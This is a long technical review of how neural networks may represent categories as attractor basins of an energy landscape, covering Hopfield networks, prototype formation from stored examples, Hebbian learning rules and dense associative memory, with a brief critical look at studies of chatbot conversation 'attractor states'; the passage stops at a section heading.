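# Attractor-basin and energy-based representations of categories in neural networks

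## Attractors, basins, energy and what "localised" means

An artificial neural network is made of simple units. Each unit holds a number, called its activity, and acts on other units through connections whose strengths are called weights. According to the attractor-basin theory of categories, an input sets the network's starting activities, and the units then act on one another repeatedly until the whole pattern of activity settles into one of a limited number of stable states. Inputs that lead to the same stable state belong to the same category.

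*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes the best-known form of the idea, a network of on-off units that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Researchers have since extended it to networks that store far more patterns, found similar behaviour in networks not designed to produce it, and asked whether it describes large language models. The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a fixed rule. Several of the words have a second meaning elsewhere in machine learning, so it helps to define them first with a very small example.

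### A ball in a double well

A network's state is the list of all its units' activities at one moment. With N units, the state is a list of N numbers, or a point in an N-dimensional state space. The update rule determines the next state from the current one. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point.

In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2022) define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This set is often a single stable fixed point, but it can also be a loop that the network runs around forever, or something more complicated. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

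An energy function assigns a number to every state, and no update moves the network to a state with a higher number. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares the state to a ball rolling downhill. If the energy also has a lower bound, the ball must end up at a local minimum or on a level stretch.

Take a network with one unit, whose activity is x, and the energy

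$$E(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

Its graph has two valleys, with minima at x = +1 and x = −1, where the energy is −1/4. The low ridge between them peaks at x = 0, where the energy is 0. If the state moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, then dx/dt = x − x³. A state that starts at 0.1 moves right, slowly at first, and ends at +1, while one that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. A state that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest push sends it toward +1 or −1, so 0 is a fixed point but not an attractor. The basin of +1 is therefore every positive number, the basin of −1 is every negative number, and 0 is the boundary.

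### Attractors of a repeated map

Computers update in jumps, so in practice the rule is usually a map f that turns one state into the next, and the network applies it repeatedly. For the double well, one such map moves the state by half of x − x³ at each step:

$$f(x) = x + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x^3)$$

From 0.1 it produces 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966, 0.998 and then 1.000 to three decimals.

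*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2020) states the standard test for whether a fixed point of a map is an attractor in the form that matters for neural networks. The test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the map stretches or shrinks small displacements along certain directions. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value at a fixed point, every small displacement dies away and the point is an attractor. If any is above 1 in absolute value, the point is not an attractor. In one dimension the Jacobian is the ordinary derivative, here 1.5 − 1.5x². The derivative is 0 at +1 and −1, so both are attractors, and 1.5 at 0, so 0 is not.

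The test is local, so it shows that a basin exists but not how far it extends. If the map above starts at x = 2, the next state is −1, on the far side of the ridge. The energy falls from 2 to −1/4, but the step is long enough to cross the ridge. Under this rule, the basin of −1 includes a separate piece to the right of +1, which the smooth rule would have sent to +1. Basins therefore depend on the update rule as well as the energy landscape.

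A basin also doesn't need an energy function, because its definition mentions only the rule and where it leads. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ordinary networks to reproduce their input images and found, using the eigenvalue test, that the training images had become attractors, although nobody had constructed an energy for the networks to minimise. They note that this seems unlikely beforehand, because in a space of d dimensions all d eigenvalues must be small at once, and the chance of that is, as a rough guess, 1 in 2^d.

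Khona and Fiete explain that one can write an energy function for a recurrent network when its weights are symmetric, meaning that the connection from unit i to unit j is as strong as the one from j to i. The network's state is then guaranteed to move downhill in energy to a fixed point. Large networks with strong asymmetric connections typically fall into cycles or chaos instead, but smaller ones can still reach stable states. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights and found that the most common outcome was a stable state. In 50 trials on one set of weights, every run finished in one of two or three end states. Occasionally the network alternated between two states or wandered within a small neighbourhood of one.

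### A category as a basin

In this theory, a category is a basin. A state belongs to the category if it lies in the basin, and the network categorises a state by running the update rule until the state stops changing. The border between two categories is the border between their basins.

The theory therefore claims more than that similar inputs get similar treatment. In the double well, 0.1 is a mixture of 55% of +1 and 45% of −1. A system that responded in proportion would give a weak response towards +1, but the settling network gives +1 in full, just as it does for 0.9. Hopfield drew this contrast between his network and the linear memories of the time. Given a blend of 60% of one stored input and 40% of another, a linear memory returns the same blend of the two outputs, which is generally meaningless. Hopfield's network would, with high probability, return the whole of the first output.

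If a network represents a category as a basin, inputs across a wide region should end in the same state, small disturbances should die out, and a tiny change of input somewhere between two categories should flip the result. These three things need not happen if the network instead encodes "dog" as a direction in its activity space, with states lying at different distances along it.

The bare theory doesn't specify what the minimum at the bottom of a basin represents. Krotov and colleagues note that the minima of such a network may correspond to single training examples or to consolidated knowledge that matches no single example. In the first case the attractor is an exemplar, one remembered instance. In the second it may be a prototype, a typical member that may not have appeared in training. A basin with one training example at its bottom is hardly a category in the everyday sense. Whether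 examples share a basin or each get their own depends on the shape of the energy function and on the training.

### Localised in state space, distributed over neurons

A basin localises a category in the sense that it picks out a region of state space, though that region may be half the space or come in pieces, as the jump from 2 to −1 showed. In an older use in the study of neural networks, "localised" describes a code in which one unit stands for one category, also called a localist code. In a distributed code, many units together represent each category, and each unit helps represent several. The two senses of "localised" are independent. A Hopfield memory, for example, has a basin in state space but is represented by a distributed code.

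A small example shows how both can be true. If a network of 100 on-off units stores two random patterns, each with about half the units on, the patterns differ in about 50 places. That is as far apart as random patterns get, so their basins can be well separated. Yet about 25 units are on in both patterns, and the state of any one of these units reveals almost nothing about which memory is active. Khona and Fiete observe the same of Hopfield-like networks generally, and add that one cannot identify a distinct assembly of cells for each memory. Hopfield called the design "delocalized", which is accurate for the neurons but not for the state space.

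The weights in a Hopfield network are also distributed. Each connection carries information about every stored pattern, as Horner and Kühn (1996) explain in *Neural Networks*, so losing some connections does not erase any particular memory.

In a winner-take-all network, separate groups of units excite their own members and inhibit the other groups until only one group remains active. Each attractor therefore has its own cells as well as its own region of state space. An ordinary image classifier also has one output unit per class, but it computes each unit's value in a single pass, with no settling. The presence or absence of a "dog unit" is therefore not evidence of whether a network has a dog basin.

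### Layers, updates and the depth of a minimum

The word "deep" causes similar confusion. A network's depth is its number of layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output, which is different from the number of updates. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one network with 10 layers, and a pass through all 10 counted as one application of the map f, or one update. They then repeatedly fed the output back in as a new input until it changed by less than 10⁻⁸.

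Krotov and colleagues stress that, in practice, an associative memory can vary its number of steps with the difficulty of the input. It can stop after 5 steps on an easy input and run for longer on a hard one, whereas a conventional 10-layer network always produces its output after exactly 10.

The depth of an energy minimum is how far it lies below the lowest pass out of its valley. In the double well, both minima have a depth of 1/4. Depth matters most when there is noise. Noise makes the state fluctuate around its attractor, and occasionally a series of pushes carries it over the pass. This happens less often when the minimum is deeper.

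Deeper basins tend to be wider, but depth and width are not the same. Adding −0.1x to the double-well energy tilts the curve. The right-hand minimum drops to about −0.35, the left-hand one rises to about −0.15, and the boundary between the basins shifts from 0 to about −0.10, so a start at −0.05 now ends on the right. Hopfield saw something similar in the state with every unit off. When the units' thresholds are zero, that state is stable but has a much higher energy than the stored patterns, and runs rarely end there. Raising the thresholds makes it a likely end point for any input that resembles none of the memories. But a basin can also be deep and narrow, so low energy alone does not show that a category takes in many inputs.

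### The transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector begins a running total, called the residual stream, to which every later stage adds its output. A typical layer has two stages, attention and a feedforward network. For each position, attention calculates the relevance of that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of information from them to the position's stream. The feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. After dozens of these layers, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and runs again.

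For a transformer, the natural candidate for the "state" is the residual stream. It fits the definitions above awkwardly, because each layer normally has its own weights and acts once per pass. There is no single map to repeat until the state stops changing, so anyone who claims to have found a basin in a transformer has to specify what counts as an update and what counts as the end of the process.

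### Basins of weights and of conversations

Everything so far concerns activation space, where the weights stay fixed and the activities move. Training changes the weights, so it moves through weight space. Each point in that space is a complete network, and the height of the landscape is the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training data. Machine-learning researchers call broad regions of weights with low loss "loss basins". A loss basin contains networks rather than inputs, and each of those networks determines a whole activation landscape, including any basins in it. Two networks with equally low loss could therefore divide up their inputs differently.

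A third use of "attractor" has become common in work on chatbots. Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude Opus 4 model described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state that appeared when copies of the model talked to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a sparse exchange of symbols. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen ran 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Four, including models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, settled into the same state, while the other three mostly did not.

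In Ko and Geiping's study, the state is the transcript and each new message is an update. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, converted each reply into 384 numbers with a separate text-encoding program, and looked at where the last replies fell. Copies of the same model tended to finish in a region of their own, which they call an "attractor-like basin", stating that the term is an analogy. Their main score for how separate the regions are is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they read any value above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models they list score less than 2. The repeated runs are better evidence, because selected debates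 rerun with three random seeds ended in comparable regions.

*Mapping LLM attractor states*, an online post, uses the idea of an attractor more loosely. It gave 1,000 long conversations to the model DeepSeek v3, asked it after each one which part felt "most alive", and sorted the replies into five clusters. A commenter objected that the clusters might come from the wording of the question. They are also clusters of text, and clustering alone does not show that a state returns after being disturbed. The work on conversations may tell us a good deal about how chatbots behave over many turns, but none of it measures the activations inside the model, so it does not show whether a transformer represents a category as a basin.

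## How stored examples merge into a category in the Hopfield network

In a Hopfield network the state, the update rule and the energy are all explicit, so one can follow unit by unit how separate memories merge into one category. Hopfield gave his units the values 0 and 1, but most later authors use −1 and +1, which shortens the algebra.

### The 1982 network

The network has N units, and s_i is the value of unit i. A weight W_ij connects each pair of units, with the same strength in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. To store K patterns, each a list of N values written ξ^μ, one sets

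$$W_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{K} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad W_{ii} = 0$$

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if their values differ. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons active at the same time strengthen their connections.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. The unit adds up its weighted input, h_i = Σ_j W_ij s_j, and takes the sign of the result. The energy is

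$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Updates never raise the energy. The terms that involve unit i add up to −s_i h_i, because W_ij and W_ji are equal. If the unit flips, this sum changes sign, so the energy changes by 2s_i h_i. But the unit flips only when s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so the change is −2|h_i|, which is negative. Since each flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left, and it must eventually stop because it has a finite number of states.

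*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains that the convergence proof requires symmetric weights and units that update one at a time. If two units share a negative weight, both start at +1, and both update at the same moment, they switch to −1 together, then back to +1, and never settle. The proof also establishes only that the network reaches a local energy minimum, which may not be a stored pattern.

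Apart from a constant, the energy equals −½ times the sum, over all stored patterns, of the squared overlap between the pattern and the current state. The overlap is the number of units that agree minus the number that disagree. The energy is therefore low wherever the state strongly resembles a stored pattern, or several of them at once. (Dense associative memories replace the square with a steeper function.)

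### How many random patterns fit

When the network starts exactly at a stored pattern, that pattern pushes every unit toward its correct value with a strength of about N. Each of the other patterns adds a push of about √N in a random direction, and together they produce interference, or crosstalk, of typical size √(KN). The network retains the memory if the first push is nearly always stronger than the crosstalk.

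Hopfield tested this with 100 units. With 5 random patterns, almost all were stable. With 15, about half drifted to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended in very different states. He put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to derive a value of 0.138N. At that load, crosstalk between the patterns would initially flip only about 0.36% of the units. But each wrong unit disturbs the others, and just above the limit the errors spread until the memories are lost.

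Dehghani points out that the 0.138N limit applies to very large networks with Hebbian weights and independent random patterns, and assumes a few wrong units are acceptable. If every unit of every pattern must be correct, the limit falls to about N/(4 ln N). For 1,000 units, that is 36 patterns instead of 138. Other learning rules can store more patterns. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives the theoretical maximum as two patterns per unit.

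Even below the limit, the network has stable states that nobody stored. These include the mirror image of each stored pattern, with every unit reversed, because reversing all the units leaves every product s_i s_j unchanged. They also include mixtures of three patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. For random patterns, such a mixture agrees with each of the three in about 75% of the units, and its energy minimum is about three-quarters as deep as that of a stored pattern. Other stable states resemble no particular pattern. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units and five memories from random states, about 85% of runs ended at a memory or its mirror image, 5% very near one, and 10% in a stable state with no obvious meaning.

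### Three examples and a prototype that nobody stored

Members of a category resemble one another, unlike random patterns, which are all about equally far apart. Hopfield briefly tested similar patterns by storing seven random patterns in a network of 100 units and adding an eighth close to one of them. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, they usually kept separate minima, but in slightly shifted positions. With a difference of 10 units, the two minima often fused.

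A network of six units is small enough to show the fusion in full. Let the prototype be +1 in every unit, and store three examples of it, each with a different one of the first three units flipped:

| State | Values of the six units | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (stored) | − + + + + + | −13 |
| Example 2 (stored) | + − + + + + | −13 |
| Example 3 (stored) | + + − + + + | −13 |
| Prototype (never stored) | + + + + + + | −15 |

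The Hebbian rule gives a weight of −1 between any two of the first three units, +1 between one of the first three and one of the last three, and +3 between any two of the last three. When the network starts at example 1, the odd unit, unit 1, receives −1 from each of units 2 and 3 and +1 from each of units 4, 5 and 6. The total is +1, so unit 1 flips from −1 to +1. It is the only unit that can change, because the other five already match the signs of their inputs. The flip lowers the energy from −13 to −15 and brings the network to the prototype, where every unit is stable. By symmetry, the network also reaches the prototype from the other two examples.

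This result depends on the ban on self-connections. If the rule also applied to each unit's connection with itself, that weight would be +3, the odd unit's input would be 1 − 3 = −2, and the unit would stay at −1. All three examples would then be stable.

The all-minus state, the prototype's mirror image, is also stable and has the same energy, −15. No other state is stable. Of the 64 possible starting states, 20 always lead to the prototype and 20 always lead to its mirror image. The other 24 can lead to either, depending on the order in which the units update, so the two basins have no sharp border.

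The prototype is the majority vote of the three examples. This kind of mixture counts as a spurious state when the stored patterns are random, and it then has higher energy than the patterns themselves. These examples are so similar that their mixture has lower energy than they do, and a network started at any of them settles into the prototype.

### When a prototype forms

Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, worked out how the energy landscape changes as examples accumulate. They started from random patterns called archetypes, made noisy copies of each, and stored only the copies, without labelling them by archetype. With few copies, the energy minima sit at the individual examples. Past a threshold number, new minima appear near the archetypes while the old ones remain. At a higher, critical number, the basins of all the examples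 of one archetype merge into a single basin. This critical number is larger when the copies are noisier. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (2026) defines an attractor network as generalising if its attractors match the archetype better than they match the examples.

McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, derived a condition for the prototype to be stable. Suppose that M of the K stored patterns are examples of one prototype, and that each example flips each unit with probability p. On average, the examples strengthen a connection by (1 − 2p)² times as much as the prototype itself would, with one factor of 1 − 2p for the unit at each end. A hundred examples with a fifth of their units flipped therefore support the prototype about as well as 36 copies of the prototype would. If the other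 stored patterns are random, the chance that a given unit of the prototype is unstable is about

$$P_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(M(1-2p)^2\sqrt{\frac{N}{2K}}\right)\right]$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. With M = 1 and p = 0, this is the ordinary formula for a single stored pattern.

The first experiment stored noisy examples of one prototype in a network of 250 units, together with up to 1,000 unrelated random patterns, nearly 30 times as many as the network could hold as separate memories. It then started the network from 100,000 noisy versions of the prototype and recorded the most common end state. With 1,000 random patterns, few examples and a flip probability of only 0.15, this state was far from the prototype. As the number of examples grew, it moved to the prototype or very near it in every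 condition, and the share of runs ending there rose toward 100%. For 1,000 random patterns and a flip probability of 0.15, the formula requires about 11 examples to reach the usual error level of 0.36%. The real networks performed somewhat worse than the theory predicted, which the paper attributes to the small number of units and examples.

A second set of experiments stored examples of many prototypes at once, in networks of up to 1,000 units:

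- With 0.05N prototypes, the network recalled them almost perfectly, even from very noisy examples.
- Around 0.138N, it found the prototypes when noise was low and examples were plentiful, but missed them by a wide margin when the flip probability reached 0.3.
- With 0.5N, it failed, and more examples did not help.

The last result shows that the formula stops applying when the other patterns are examples of other prototypes. Those patterns reinforce one another, so the crosstalk grows as fast as the support for the prototype. The formula treats them as independent and therefore wrongly predicts that, with enough examples, the support will always exceed the crosstalk. The limit of about 0.138N then applies to the number of categories, however many examples each one has. This is still a large gain, since a network that could store only a few dozen unrelated memories can summarize thousands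 of related ones.

All the runs in these experiments started near a prototype, so they show that prototypes dominate their own neighbourhoods but not whether they dominate the whole state space. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) stored 100 examples of each of 20 prototypes in a 256-unit network, with a flip probability of 0.2, and started the network from 10,000 random states. None of the 2,000 examples was stable, but the runs reached roughly 2,000 different spurious states. An input that resembles no known category can therefore still settle into a stable state, so stability alone does not show that a state represents a category.

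Prototype and spurious states differ in how stable their units are. In a prototype, all the units are about equally stable, while a spurious state tends to have a very stable core and many units that are close to flipping. A simple classifier trained on these stability profiles from 10 networks could tell learned, spurious and prototype states apart in 100 new networks. According to the same study, no sharp line separates a network that stores examples from one that stores prototypes. A network between the two may do neither, because the examples are too numerous to be stored individually but too few or too noisy to form a prototype.

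### Learning rules compared

Hopfield's rule is one of many Hebbian rules, seven of which Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) compared in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*. Their networks used 0/1 units with few active at a time, which is closer to the brain than Hopfield's patterns, in which about half the units are active. They made each example by randomly reassigning 10%, 25% or 50% of a prototype's active units. The network was trained on each example once, without a label, and then had to recover the exact prototype from a new distorted example. They measured capacity as the largest number of prototypes for which the network succeeded 90% of the time.

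In a network of 400 units with 10% distortion, about five examples per prototype were enough to reach the 90% level. The table gives relative scores for networks of that size. Each column divides 100 points among the seven rules, so the scores are useful for comparing rules but are not success rates.

| Learning rule | Storing single patterns | Extracting prototypes | Extracting prototypes: resistance to correlated data |
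|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebbian, counting joint activity only | 6.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Hopfield's rule, adapted to sparse patterns | 12.4 | 15.1 | 17.5 |
| Covariance | 12.5 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Presynaptic covariance | 12.9 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
| Willshaw, with on/off weights | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bayesian (BCP) | 21.0 | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Bayesian (BOMs) | 21.2 | 23.6 | 17.7 |

The Willshaw rule sets a connection to full strength the first time its two units are active together. It stores single patterns fairly well but fails completely at extracting prototypes, because a chance feature of one example counts as much as a feature shared by all of them. Extracting a prototype requires weights that depend on how often units are active together.

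The two Bayesian rules, which set weights from the logarithms of probabilities, have the highest capacity, but a rule that keeps memories separate well can be slow to merge them. With only a few prototypes to learn, the Bayesian rules did worse than most of the others. They tended to create attractors for individual examples and spurious attractors close to the prototype, and the network recalled those instead of the prototype.

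### Why similar memories are hard to keep apart

Merging is useful for forming a category but makes it harder to remember each member. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, explain this problem by the overlap between patterns. If two patterns are alike, any state close to one is also close to the other, so both pull on it at once, which increases errors and reduces capacity.

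Kropff and Treves (2007), in *Uninformative memories will prevail*, traced the fall in capacity to crosstalk that no longer cancels out. The standard rule for sparse 0/1 patterns subtracts the average activity of the whole network from each neuron's activity, then multiplies the results for each pair of neurons. If all neurons are active equally often, the crosstalk from different memories has random signs and mostly cancels out. But correlated memories share some neurons more than others. A neuron that is active in many memories is above the network average most of the time, so its contributions mostly have the same sign, and the crosstalk grows in proportion to the number of memories.

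Their remedy is to subtract each sending neuron's own average, which they call its popularity. In simulations, they counted how many patterns the network could store before fewer than 70% were retrievable. Under the standard rule, this number grew in proportion to the connections per neuron when the patterns were uncorrelated, but when they were correlated it stopped growing and fell toward zero in the largest networks. The popularity rule restored the steady growth.

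In the repaired network, some memories are more easily lost than others. A neuron that is active in half of all memories provides the most information about which memory is present, but it also produces the most crosstalk. Memories that rely on such neurons need more connections to remain retrievable, so random damage destroys them first. Kropff and Treves suggest that this could explain why some patients with brain damage lose their knowledge of animals and other living things but keep their knowledge of tools. On this account, one network can store both kinds of concept, which differ only in how their members overlap.

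Ido Kanter and Haim Sompolinsky found a different solution, which Yampolskaya and Mehta call the projection rule. It measures the overlaps between all the stored patterns and corrects the weights for them. In the six-unit network, again without self-connections, this rule reverses the earlier result, making all three examples stable and the prototype unstable. If the network starts at all +1, whichever of the first three units updates first flips to −1, and the state lands on one of the examples. The learning rule alone therefore determines whether the same three inputs produce one category or three separate memories.

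### Categories as attractors, before and after 1982

Dehghani notes that Shun'ichi Amari, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen had built associative memories by the early 1970s, and that William Little had studied lasting states in a recurrent network of on-off units. Hopfield's contribution was to combine recall, symmetric weights and a falling energy in one model.

Anderson and three colleagues had already applied attractors to categories in 1977, in a model called the "brain state in a box". Its units take continuous values between a lower and an upper limit, and these limits form the box. Feedback through Hebbian weights amplifies the state until it reaches the limits and settles in a corner. Each corner can serve as a category, and Anderson and his colleagues used the model to explain categorical perception, in which people hear a smooth range of speech sounds as a few distinct ones.

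Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice used attractors in 1991 to explain reading errors after brain damage. They trained a network to turn the spellings of 40 words into patterns of meaning, with feedback connections that pulled a roughly correct meaning to the exact one. When they damaged the network, some of its errors were words that looked like the right one, and others were words related in meaning. Patients with deep dyslexia also make both kinds of error. Damage shifts the borders between basins, so an input can end up in a neighbouring basin.

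Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Neural Categories* is both a popular account and a criticism of the idea. It describes a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are blue, furry and egg-shaped, glow in the dark and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which are red, smooth, dark cubes that contain palladium. One network has a unit for each of the five properties, with Hebbian connections between every pair. Given a furry, egg-shaped object that is reddish purple, the network settles into a state that predicts a glow and vanadium. The category "blegg" exists only as an attractor and has no unit of its own.

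Yudkowsky objects mainly that recurrent networks may oscillate, behave chaotically or take a very long time to settle, which makes them poorly suited to recognising objects such as tigers. He adds that they can count evidence twice as it travels back and forth between units, and that the number of connections grows with the square of the number of properties. He prefers a network with a central "category" unit connected to each property, which produces an answer in one step. This is a localist code, which he thinks is probably closer to how the brain works.

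Hopfield proved that symmetric networks that update one unit at a time cannot oscillate or behave chaotically, but his proof sets no useful limit on how long they take to settle. In practice, small networks settle quickly. Lansner and colleagues allowed at most 15 rounds of updating, and fewer than 1% of recalls failed to settle at the loads where they measured capacity. Fifteen rounds would still take three-quarters of a second at the 20 steps per second that Yudkowsky assumes for neurons.

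Yudkowsky acknowledges that the central unit also has a drawback. Direct connections between properties can record that red objects never glow, even when they are bleggs in every other respect, but a network whose properties are connected only through the central unit cannot store that exception.

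## How sharpness turns features into prototypes in dense associative memory

The Hopfield energy adds up squared overlaps. The square limits how many patterns a network can hold and how alike they can be before they merge. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) replaced the square with a steeper function, so that a network can store many more patterns than it has units. When the network learns to classify images, the steepness also affects whether its memories become fragments shared by several categories or whole members of one.

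### A steeper energy

The energy of a dense associative memory is

$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} F\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i^{\mu} s_i\right), \qquad F(x) = x^n$$

The sum inside the brackets is the overlap between the state and pattern μ. With n = 2, the energy is the Hopfield energy, apart from a constant and a factor of ½. To update a unit, the network compares the energy with that unit at +1 and at −1, holding the others fixed, and chooses the state with the lower energy.

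Suppose a state of 100 units has an overlap of 80 with the pattern the network should recover and, by chance, an overlap of 20 with an unrelated one. The first overlap is 4 times as large as the second, but its contribution to the energy is 16 times as large at n = 2, 64 times at n = 3 and about a million times at n = 10. At high powers, the energy therefore depends almost entirely on the closest pattern.

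Krotov and Hopfield's smallest example has three units and four memories. The third unit should be +1 if the first two differ and −1 if they match, and the memories are the four combinations that follow this rule. Any two units agree in two of the memories and disagree in the other two, so all the Hebbian weights are zero. At n = 2, all eight possible states have an energy of −12, so energy doesn't distinguish the memories from the other states. At n = 3, the four stored states have an energy of −24 and the other four have +24. If the first two units are held fixed and the third moves to the lower energy, it always takes the correct value.

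### Capacity

To find the capacity for random patterns, Krotov and Hopfield start the network at one of them and ask whether flipping a unit would lower the energy. The pattern's own term opposes the flip with a strength of about 2nN^(n−1). The other patterns add a random amount, and the ratio of the first quantity to the typical size of the second is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^{n-1}}{(2n-3)!!\,K}}$$

where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. The number of patterns K can therefore grow as N^(n−1) before the ratio becomes too small. Elizabeth Gardner had found the same growth for a closely related model in 1987, as Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, recount. For a typical pattern to be stable without a single wrong unit, the limit is

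$$K_{\max} \approx \frac{N^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}$$

Krotov and Hopfield tested this with 100 units and 2,000 random patterns, running the network from 10,000 random states until it stopped changing.

| Power n | Error-free capacity from the formula (N = 100) | Ratio with 2,000 patterns stored | Outcome of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.22 | Memories not recovered |
| 3 | 360 | 1.3 | Memories not recovered |
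| 4 | 7,240 | 5.8 | Sharp peak at perfect recovery |
| 5 and above | above 100,000 | above 20 | Every run ended at a memory |

Dehghani tested the formula directly at n = 2, 3 and 4 and found that its coefficient is too conservative for networks of modest size. The exponent is reliable. Odd powers remove one kind of spurious attractor, the mirror image of a stored pattern. The mirror image has an overlap of −N with the pattern, so an odd power gives it high energy instead of low.

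### Two thousand learned memories

Random patterns have no categories, so Krotov and Hopfield turned to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their network had 784 units for the pixels and 10 for the labels, one per digit. A complete pattern is an image with its label, and the network classifies an image by filling in the missing label.

The 2,000 memories in this network started as random numbers, and backpropagation adjusted them to reduce classification errors, rather than storing images in them. Each memory has 784 pixel weights and 10 label weights. To classify an image, the network keeps the pixel units fixed at the image, starts every label unit at −1, and updates each label unit once instead of running until it settles. Each update compares the energy with that label unit on and off. The label with the largest output is the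 answer. The function F is a rectified power, which equals xⁿ when the overlap x is positive and zero when it is negative.

Accuracy barely depended on the power n. A follow-up paper, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017), lists test errors of 1.51% at n = 2, 1.44% at n = 3, 1.61% at n = 20 and 1.80% at n = 30. But the memories looked very different. At n = 2 and 3, they were patterns of light and dark that resembled no digit but could help to recognise several. At n = 20, many were legible digits, and at n = 30 most were whole digits or large parts of them. Krotov and Hopfield call this change the feature-to-prototype transition.

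They measured it in two ways. First, they counted how many digit label units each memory had a positive weight to at the end of training. At small n, most memories had positive weights to three to five label units, while at n = 30 more than 40% had a positive weight to exactly one. Second, they counted, for each test image, the memories that contributed at least 90% as much to the decision as the strongest one. At small n there were often many. At n = 30, for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, only the strongest memory met that threshold.

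The second measure partly reflects the arithmetic, since sharpening F would reduce the number of strong contributors even if the memories stayed the same. A memory's contribution grows roughly as its overlap to the power n − 1, so at n = 30 a memory with an overlap 1% below the best contributes only 75% as much. The vote count is better evidence that training produced different memories.

It's also hard to credit the power alone, because other settings changed with it. The networks with n = 20 and 30 worked better with a training objective that weighted large errors far more heavily (an exponent parameter of about 30, against 2 to 4 at small n), and they used a higher temperature, a number that scales the overlaps down. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory*, found that the best settings in the original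 model shift dramatically with n. Large powers can also produce numbers too large for the usual 32-bit format. With 10,000 units and n = 30, an intermediate value can reach 10¹²⁰. Dividing the overlaps by N and moving the scaling inside F fixes both problems, which allows a cleaner comparison between powers.

### Prototype or exemplar

In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) varied power and temperature separately. They trained 100 memories on 200 MNIST images, 20 of each digit, and wrote each memory as a weighted sum of the training images. At low powers, a memory combined many different digits with small positive and negative weights. At high power and high temperature, a few images of one digit made up nearly all of a memory. At intermediate powers and a temperature near the top of their range, a memory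 blended about 50 to 100 images.

A memory made from dozens of images is a prototype in the ordinary sense, while one made from two or three is closer to an exemplar. Krotov and Hopfield describe their large-n memories as constructed rather than copied from training images. They had 30 training images for every memory, whereas Boukacem and colleagues had two, so there were far fewer images to average into each memory.

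The categories also formed in a different order. At n = 3, the memories spread out over most digits at about the same time. At n = 30, all 100 memories first became nearly identical and looked like a 1. Some then drifted to a mixture of digits and split off, and groups later split again. Similar digits separated late. For example, the memories that would become 3s and 5s were the same until about the 1,800th pass through the data. The sequence was largely the same from run to run.

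Memories can also be readable when the energy is exponential instead of polynomial. In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, Thériault and Tantari (2025) trained a related model of this kind on MNIST with only 25 memories, and the memories became recognisable digits.

### What becomes localist

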